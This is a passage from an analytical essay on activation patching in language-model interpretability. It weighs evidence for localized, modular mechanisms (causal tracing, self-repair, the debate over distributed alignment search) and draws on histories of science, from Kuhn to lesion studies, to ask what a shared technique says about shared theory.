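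Mueller considers the reply that networks are continuous, so each of several overlapping causes should still have some measurable effect. He accepts much of this, noting that causes in networks often add up and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But he answers that researchers usually apply a cut-off and treat every effect below it as irrelevant, which turns a graded score into a yes-or-no judgment. A component whose effect is small because another does the same job is then left out of the circuit. These omissions may also be systematic. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, patching one component at a time will repeatedly miss those kinds.

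A ranking by effect on the output can also leave out the steps that build an important intermediate result. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence doesn't always carry through a chain, so one component can strongly affect a later one, and the later one can strongly affect the answer, even though the first has little effect on the answer.

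Mueller found a practical example in one of the sparse feature circuits that Marks and colleagues had published for Pythia-70M. The circuit, which continues numbered lists, contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. No other feature in the circuit fed into it, so the circuit didn't show how the model recognized a sequence. He repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's answer, and found features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers in citations, which probably reflected the sample of text. Including every local dependence would make a circuit too large to understand, so the researcher has to decide what counts as part of the mechanism.

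Whether researchers can safely chain effects together depends on the units they choose. Mueller argues that they could if all the relevant information had to pass through one unit. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is such a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret. Heads, neurons and sparse features are easier to interpret, but researchers have no general reason to expect any of them to be bottlenecks.

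### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are worth measuring because they reveal how components work together, an idea they take from epidemiology. They do not recommend abandoning patching or trying to eliminate interactions. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives the example of clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one becomes female, and she can produce offspring only by mating with a male. The group therefore affects offspring both by causing a female to exist and by providing her with a mate. An analysis that discarded this interaction would find no effect of the group on offspring.

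They also contrast two kinds of disease. Acid reflux is an example of an interaction, because the damage it does to the oesophagus heals if the reflux stops, and so leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. High doses of radiation have a pure indirect effect, because they permanently damage the reproductive organs, and that damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues. A doctor who knows which pattern applies knows whether removing the original cause will still help.

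In the indirect object circuit, the interactions carry information of this kind. The name movers and most of the backups that resemble them have positive denoising effects and negative interactions. Interactions are positive for both the heads that detect repetition, whose denoising effects are near zero, and the negative name movers, whose denoising effects are negative. To measure both quantities, a researcher who has already noised a component needs only one more patched run to denoise it, plus the unpatched corrupted run that all components share.

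A component's interaction score can still mislead, because it combines the component's interactions with the rest of the network into one number. Backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed, yet its interaction score is 0.002, which suggests that its effect hardly depends on context. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore a useful check on a single score, but it doesn't guarantee that the component will behave the same way when a researcher removes other components.

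Interactions with the same sign can also have different causes. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, and both are linked to the S-inhibition heads. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful because the S-inhibition head was passing on their information. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that the negative name movers do. Only measurements on pairs of heads distinguished these two relationships.

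Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups, partly by removing whole groups at once. They caution that this circuit's modularity "cannot be assumed for arbitrary models and tasks". Where many components share several functions, an interaction score mixes their contributions and has no clear meaning. This limits the case for treating interactions as information, because they were easiest to interpret in a circuit that researchers already understood, and an unfamiliar network has no known groups to guide them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interaction scores to narrow the search for groups of components, but acknowledge that the scores cannot replace that search.

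## Experiments that test the localized picture

If a few components with stable roles produce a behaviour, changing those components should be the best way to change the behaviour. Removing one of them should also leave the rest of the network working as before, and researchers using different methods should find the same mechanism. Experiments have tested each of these predictions, most often on factual recall and the indirect object task.

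### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues had compared their tracing and editing results only as averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in groups of five and recorded what fraction of the lost probability each group restored. They then used ROME to insert a false version of the fact at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest.

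The results did not show this. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
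| Both | 94.8% |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found that adding causal tracing results to the choice of layer explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit success. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, yet edits in that range generally succeed.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Most of the difference between layers therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, leaving little other variation for tracing to explain. The result also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a localization method that sets states to zero. These checks are stronger evidence than the 94.7%.

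Tracing restores a right answer and ROME inserts a wrong one, so the mismatch might have come from comparing two different tasks. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit:

- **Tracing reversal** makes the model answer the intact prompt as it would if noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the right answer.
- **Fact amplification** raises it further.
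- **Fact forcing** makes the model give the right answer even when noise hides the subject.

They carried out each with ROME, with the related method MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It helped most clearly with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy prompts as tracing, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

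Hase and colleagues still defend causal tracing. They argue that it shows where a model's states carry information during a run, which need not indicate which weights to change. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average. To explain why edits succeed in so many places, they suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with earlier evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

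The defence is reasonable, but it means that ROME's success is not evidence for the localized hypothesis. The edit works about equally well where the trace is weak, so its success neither confirms nor refutes the trace.

### Signals and the weights that produce them

*Weight Patching* separates the two questions experimentally. The researchers give the same prompt to a base model and to a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They copy either the activation or the weights of one component from the trained version into the base model, then check whether the base model's internal state moves towards a direction that represents the instruction. They find this direction by averaging the difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction.

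Researchers copied activations and weights into Llama-3.2-3B to study how it follows an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced the trained model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of that ability, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. The researchers concluded that early neurons produce the signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on.

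They checked this by tracing back from the 20 top-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. On average, weight patching had independently found between 34% and 37% of these neurons across six kinds of instruction and three Llama models. The agreement is partial, but it supports the idea that a strong patching effect can mark a junction that a signal passes through.

Weight patching finds only weights that differ between the two versions, so it misses any part of the mechanism that the base model already had. The researchers also tested only six of the benchmark's instructions, because the directions they found for the rest were too weak to use.

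### Compensation after damage

The backup heads in the indirect object circuit compensate when a researcher removes the name movers. McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

They used two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The first converts the layer's output directly into logits to measure how much it adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how far the top answer's logit falls. Replacing a layer's output should lower that logit by at least as much as the layer adds directly, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most layers, the logit fell by less.

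When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer added more to the top answer, and late MLP layers, which usually hold the top answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, these responses offset about 70% of the lost contribution. They were also fairly regular, and at layer 23 of 32 the size of the contribution removed accounted for 92% of the variation in the response.

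One result from the same experiments favours the localized picture. Attention layers other than the one that compensated hardly changed what they added to the answer, so McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as loosely coupled. They caution that later layers might still use information from the missing layer, and that the compensating layer could have replaced that information too.

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation after removing single heads, on a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined it as follows:

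self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or MLP layer could respond.

Layer normalization causes some of the self-repair seen when a head is removed. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it reduces the stream's norm, so the final normalization scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The result also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Setting one head's output in Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head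 had been contributing positively to that logit.

Later measurements differ on the remaining causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent backups oppose the main signal all along. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false, weakening the signal for the verdict in steps and measuring 81 later units. The responses of 68 units fitted a straight line, with 52 of these units opposing the signal and 16 passing it on. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a different balance in GPT-2 XL, which regained 0.97 logits with ten heads removed. Of this, 0.51 came from remaining components that contributed more to the answer, and the rest came from weaker suppression and normalization.

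These findings may be compatible. A unit whose response follows a straight line can switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, and Ahmad and colleagues saw this when they reversed the signal strongly enough. They also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so their count of opposing units does not describe the whole network. If the straight-line account is right, patching a component changes the rest of the network predictably, and a researcher could in principle correct for the change.

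Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually. Further interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

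GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern. Much of what researchers know about patching comes from GPT-2 small, so they may have underestimated how much of a layer's output the next layer undoes in newer models.

### Patching directions

Replacing a whole component tests everything it carries at once, and a component may carry several things. Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to patch a single direction and leave the rest of the state alone:

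patched state = original state + (p′ − p)v

Here v is a direction of length 1, p is how far the original state extends along v, and p′ is the same quantity for the state from the other run. The method uses gradient descent to find the v for which the patched model's behavior best matches what a stated algorithm predicts. It can find a variable spread over many neurons, which patching neurons one at a time would miss.

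Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries x, but the patch actually uses variation in the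 first unit to switch on the second.

Real MLP layers leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on anything. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the indirect object task. They tried the MLP neurons in layer 8, which the published circuit leaves out, and the residual stream after layer 8:

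| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the MLP layer had a large effect even though patching the whole layer had almost none, and it lost most of that effect when the part that no later computation uses was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of name position.

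The same mechanism may explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the old one.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information and make three main objections.

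They began with the three-unit network and applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test along with the misleading one. This objection holds only if the remaining part is not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues stretch it to length 1 before they patch along it, which brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under the same procedure, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden state. The example is therefore too small for the test to distinguish the two directions, and it does not support either side.

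Wu and colleagues' second objection is to the measurements. The MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer doesn't change. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone.

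Wu and colleagues criticized the experiments on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, which is good advice for any learned patch.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues also found that patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flips about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP layer flips about 4%. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Whichever name is used, an effect on the output does not show that the model ordinarily uses the patched direction.

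Wu and colleagues then tested the heads in layer 8, two of which Wang and colleagues had named as S-inhibition heads. Leaving out either of these two damaged the learned direction most, as expected. But no single head could flip the answer, and the two together flipped fewer than 20% of answers. Wu and colleagues concluded that name position is distributed across the heads. Counting flips makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because a head that produces a third of the change needed for a flip scores zero. The result does show that the two named heads are not sufficient on their own.

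### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to learned directions and features largely because individual neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

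In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the network's design and weak interpretability tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with the network's size and training data unchanged. The essay presents its wider claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

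Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

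This supports using neurons as units, but it does not show that behaviours are localized. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If a fact reaches the answer by several routes, it might also be possible to edit it in several places, which would fit the results for GPT-J.

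The number of neurons involved can also be large. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter on any one token. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that paper's figures come from one Qwen model, in which keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the blocks chosen for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A researcher who patches neurons in a larger model may therefore have far more of them to account for, even if each one is readable.

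In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### States the model never produces

In the three-unit network, every real input gives a hidden state of the form (x, 0, x). The patched state (3, 2, 1) does not have that form, so no input could have produced it. Grant and colleagues (2026) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often push a model's states outside their natural range in this way.

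Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it lies along directions that do not affect the model's behaviour, and harmful if it activates hidden pathways. In the example, moving the first unit from 1 to 3 changes nothing, while moving the second from 0 to 2 creates the misleading result. They also adapted a training penalty that keeps patched states closer to natural ones, which makes harmful departures less likely but does not rule them out.

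Patching a whole component between two real prompts is safer than patching a learned direction, because the model computes the patched value on one of the prompts, and only its combination with the rest of the run is new. Setting a component to zero may give it a value the model never computes on a real prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on a common scale, where 1 is a unit's value on the original prompt, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Setting a unit to zero or to its average puts it at a different point on this scale for each prompt, so the same procedure removes different amounts of the signal. Between −1 and 1, later units responded almost linearly. Below −1 the responses levelled off, so effects measured there are a poor guide to the model's behavior on real prompts.

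### More than one explanation

Even when a patch uses natural states and the right units, other explanations may fit equally well. Wu and colleagues point out that a network that computes x − x + x can be described as copying its input in two ways, because either positive term could be the copy. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their own example. If someone describes the hidden state with rotated axes, the misleading direction takes over the role of the third unit, so calling the third unit the real carrier assumes that the network's given units are the natural ones. They argue that this assumption is safer in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

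Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true, so that they could list every candidate explanation. They tested the field's two main strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to state an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network.

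Networks this small may have more or fewer rival explanations than large ones trained on varied data. Nobody can check, because nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model. The paper also asks whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that lets researchers predict and control a model could be useful even if others also fit.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about matching networks to algorithms. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, they showed that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. This is roughly because a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, recovering the input from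 any state that still identifies it and then computing the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score on the indirect object task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

This does not undermine ordinary patching, which copies states without transforming them. Linear maps are also much less able to introduce a computation that the network doesn't perform. But a high score under interchange interventions is evidence about the network only if the map is restricted, and researchers have to justify that restriction on other grounds, such as independent evidence that models represent variables linearly.

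### Where the picture holds

Localization has the best support in narrow tasks where the prompts differ in one respect. The clearest case is the true-or-false verdicts that Ahmad and colleagues studied. In each of four models from different families, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. That share is high for models of this size, but nearly half of the effect lies elsewhere, and the task allows only two answers. Name position in GPT-2 small is a similar case if the unit is a direction in the residual stream rather than a single head.

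For facts, the evidence supports the weaker claim that middle MLP layers and the subject's last token matter on average. The causal trace of an individual fact poorly predicts where an edit will work, and many neurons contribute to recalling the fact.

Instruction following falls between the two cases. In *Weight Patching*, neurons and heads played the same respective roles for all six instructions, but the most important components overlapped little between instructions. Restoring the early neurons found for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction and somewhat with others. The general roles may carry over between tasks even when the specific components differ.

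The evidence for modularity is weaker than the evidence for localization. Compensation appears across model families and on ordinary text, so a component's measured effect usually includes the responses of other components. But the compensation is often regular enough to describe, and when researchers remove one attention layer, few other attention layers seem to compensate, so the components are still partly separable. Most of the experiments that intervened on specific components used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and many used GPT-2, which lacks the layer-by-layer correction found in most of the newer families.

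## What a shared tool shows about a shared theory

The localized picture is accurate for some behaviours but not others, so its accuracy alone can't explain why activation patching became so common. Researchers may believe the picture anyway, or they may use patching for reasons that have little to do with it.

Using a technique is weak evidence of a belief if many people without that belief use it too. Suppose half of all interpretability researchers believe networks consist of separable components. If 90% of the believers and 20% of the others use patching, then 82% of its users are believers. If 80% of the others use it, the figure is only 53%, so knowing that someone uses patching is almost no help in predicting whether they hold the belief. The second case is a real possibility because researchers can run a patch on any network, however it is organized.

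Historians, philosophers and sociologists have studied several fields whose members shared a technique. The amount of theory those members also shared varied widely between fields.

### Worked examples without agreed rules

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm. He used the word so loosely that one sympathetic reader counted at least 22 senses, and in a 1969 postscript he distinguished two of them. The broad sense covers everything that holds a group of specialists together, including its formulas, its models of what the world is made of, its values and its standard examples. The narrow sense covers only the standard examples, which he renamed exemplars. These are the solved problems that students meet in textbooks and laboratories, and later in journals.

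Exemplars teach people to see a new problem as similar to an old one. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then treated a real pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealized ones, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing from a hole as similar to Huygens's pendulum. One law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", covers all three problems, but Kuhn pointed out that the words mean very little to someone who has never worked through the problems.

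People can therefore agree that a piece of work is a model for other work and still disagree about why it succeeded, sometimes without noticing. In the first half of the nineteenth century, someone could be a professional chemist without believing in atoms. Kuhn's chapter *The Priority of Paradigms* describes an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, but the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

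The indirect object circuit is a good candidate for an exemplar in interpretability. Students reproduce it in online courses, and researchers test new search methods on it. Someone can use it to learn how to choose matched prompts, rank heads and assign them roles without considering whether networks in general are modular.

Kuhn's account also makes it hard to interpret a paper's silence about its assumptions. He thought scientists seldom state their rules while they trust their examples, and start to argue about the rules when that trust weakens. If a patching paper states no assumptions about modularity, the researcher may have none or may find them too obvious to mention.

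### Cooperation without consensus

Kuhn described people with a common training, whereas Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied people with very little in common. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape the evolution and distribution of species. He depended on hobby collectors, trappers, farmers and university administrators, most of whom had no interest in his theories.

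Grinnell got usable data from the collectors by prescribing exactly how to preserve a specimen and record where and when they had caught it. They did not need to understand ecology to do this, and they could go on enjoying their camping trips. Star and Griesemer concluded that "standardizing methods is different from standardizing theory". The participants could focus on how to do the work instead of why, on which they might have disagreed.

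The museum also relied on what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize. One was California, which the collectors mapped with trails and campsites and the biologists mapped with the same outline but with ecological zones inside it.

A grid of patching scores has some of these properties. One researcher may read it as a map of where a model stores facts, and another as a list of sites worth testing further. But different readings alone don't make something a boundary object. Star objected in *This is Not a Boundary Object* that users of the concept had concentrated on this flexibility, though the original account also covered how people organised work around the object and moved between its loose common use and more precise local uses. Most patching studies also lack the museum's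 division of labour. Grinnell's collectors could leave the theory to him, but the people who run patches usually interpret the results themselves.

In *Trading Zone*, Galison found a similar kind of cooperation within physics. He compared theorists, experimenters and instrument builders to neighbouring cultures that trade. In Colombia's Cauca Valley, for example, landowners and peasants agree on the price of eggs even though they understand money differently. The landowners regard money as neutral, while some of the peasants who trade with them believe that a secretly baptized banknote will return to its owner and bring other notes with it.

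Galison's main scientific example is the early twentieth-century dispute over the electron's mass. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought that this mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field. Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere, while Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a further force to hold Lorentz's electron together. Albert Einstein started instead from how clocks and rulers measure time and space. All four accepted that measurements of fast electrons by Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer could decide between their theories. When Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote that he had to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had carried out the experiment correctly but accepted that it was relevant.

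Makelov and colleagues had a similar dispute with Wu and colleagues over patching directions. Both groups used the same test and agreed on what kind of evidence matters, but they had different accounts of what the network was doing.

Galison also argued that theory, experiment and instruments change at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed physical theory in 1926 and 1927, spectroscopists kept measuring much as they had before. So the continued use of a technique is poor evidence that the theory around it has stayed the same.

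### A technique that brought a theory with it

Techniques can also spread beliefs. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura used interviews and laboratory observation to study why so many American cancer researchers turned to molecular biology. She found that they had adopted a "standardized package" that combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing oncogenes with recombinant DNA techniques for isolating, copying and altering genes.

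Nobody could do this kind of work until the mid-1970s, and at first only specialists in the techniques could do it efficiently. By the early 1980s, a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes, order enzymes and DNA probes by post, and use machines for some of the steps. One student with no experience of DNA sequencing worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months. Standard methods cut the time, skill and money needed to start, and the theory supplied a stream of experiments likely to produce publishable results.

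The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. A graduate student told Fujimura that he had moved into the field after his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." An oncogene researcher described the next steps as obvious: identify the protein, clone its gene, sequence the gene. Fujimura concluded that by 1984 people were joining the bandwagon mainly because it was a bandwagon.

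Fujimura asked researchers why they had changed direction rather than inferring their motives from their papers, so the findings are strong evidence that a method can spread for reasons of cost and career. They do not count against the oncogene theory. J. Michael Bishop, one of its leading advocates, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for work on the origin of oncogenes.

Over time, it also became hard to tell whether people used the package because it was convenient or because they believed the theory behind it. Fujimura's later book *Crafting Science* recounts how, within about a decade, cancer came to be seen as a disease of the genes rather than a varied set of diseases. People who had adopted the package because it gave them feasible projects were working, teaching and applying for grants in its terms. If patching spread in the same way, its users might have come to think of networks as collections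 of components because their software presents them that way.

Patching, with its libraries, tutorials and standard prompts, resembles the technical half of Fujimura's package. It is less clear whether patching has a theoretical half. Fujimura allowed that other packages might combine a type of problem with a method, without a theory. Patching combined with the problem "find the circuit for this task" would fit that description.

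### Lesions and what they assume

The closest methodological parallel to patching comes from neuroscience. In 1861, Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" and whose autopsy showed damage in the left frontal lobe. Broca and many later neurologists reasoned that a damaged area normally does whatever the patient can no longer do. This inference assumes that the brain has parts with distinct functions and that the undamaged parts go on working as before. In a 1994 critique, the psychologist Martha Farah called the second assumption the "locality assumption". Backup heads in language models violate the equivalent assumption, because they change what they do when other heads are disabled.

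A single deficit is also ambiguous, because the task a patient fails may be harder than the one the patient passes. Neuropsychologists therefore came to prefer double dissociations, in which another patient shows the opposite pattern, because difficulty can't explain both patients. But David Plaut showed in 1995 that double dissociations don't require modules either. He damaged an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Depending on the damage, the network became worse at concrete words than abstract ones or the reverse, although it had no separate component for either.

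Neuroscientists had used lesions to argue for precise localization before Karl Lashley used them to argue against it. In 1929 he reported that rats' performance in mazes depended more on how much cortex he had removed than on where he had removed it. Farah did not reject evidence from brain damage either. To explain the same patients, she proposed models in which damage to one part changes how the rest behaves.

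For more than a century, people who disagreed about modules still used lesion studies. They agreed that damage was informative but argued about what one could infer from it.

*Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a forum post, treats lesion experiments and activation patching as the same technique and warns that such techniques reveal nothing about the structure of a microprocessor, whose design engineers fully understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran this experiment in simulation and published it in 2017, though the post calls it a thought experiment. They disabled the transistors of an old chip one at a time and found some that only one of three video games needed, but it would be wrong to conclude that these transistors were specialized for that game.

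The warning applies most directly to experiments that set a component to zero and check which tasks fail. Patching between matched prompts tests a narrower contrast, and path patching can follow a signal from one component to the next, which Jonas and Kording's lesions could not do. But a researcher using either method can still misidentify a component's role by inferring it from one task.

### Assumptions that help by failing

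In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson explained how scientists can make progress with assumptions that turn out to be false. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns those operations to parts of the system. Bechtel and Richardson treated both as heuristics, strategies that make a hard problem manageable but can fail. Both work best when the parts interact weakly.

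One of their cases is fermentation. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he attributed the whole process to a single enzyme he called zymase. Fermentation actually takes about a dozen linked reactions and many enzymes. But his claim gave chemists something definite to look for in the juice, and they worked out the real sequence by studying how his simple account failed.

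The discovery of backup heads followed the same pattern on a small scale. Wang and colleagues had expected GPT-2 small to fail without its name movers, and that expectation was useful because it was specific enough for a test to show it was wrong.

A researcher can therefore act as though components were separable while doubting that they are, much as Nanda did with linearity in attribution patching. A working heuristic differs from a belief in how people respond when it fails. It is productive only if researchers check for failure, and those who stop at a ranking of components never do.

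### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Interpretability researchers have debated how much theory they share. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, contrary to the common description of the field. In Sharkey's view, the field inherited it from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of mental processes using artificial neural networks.

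Interpretability inherited from neuroscience the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. It also inherited methods. Sharkey compares causal interventions in networks to burning or cooling parts of a brain and to stimulating neurons with light. The standards for a worthwhile result carried over too. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

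Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that networks contained interpretable structure, but had trouble because many neurons responded to unrelated things. From 2022 they turned to superposition and sparse autoencoders. Sharkey thinks this second wave entered a crisis in 2025, partly because nobody could satisfactorily define a feature. As a possible way out, Sharkey suggests dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations.

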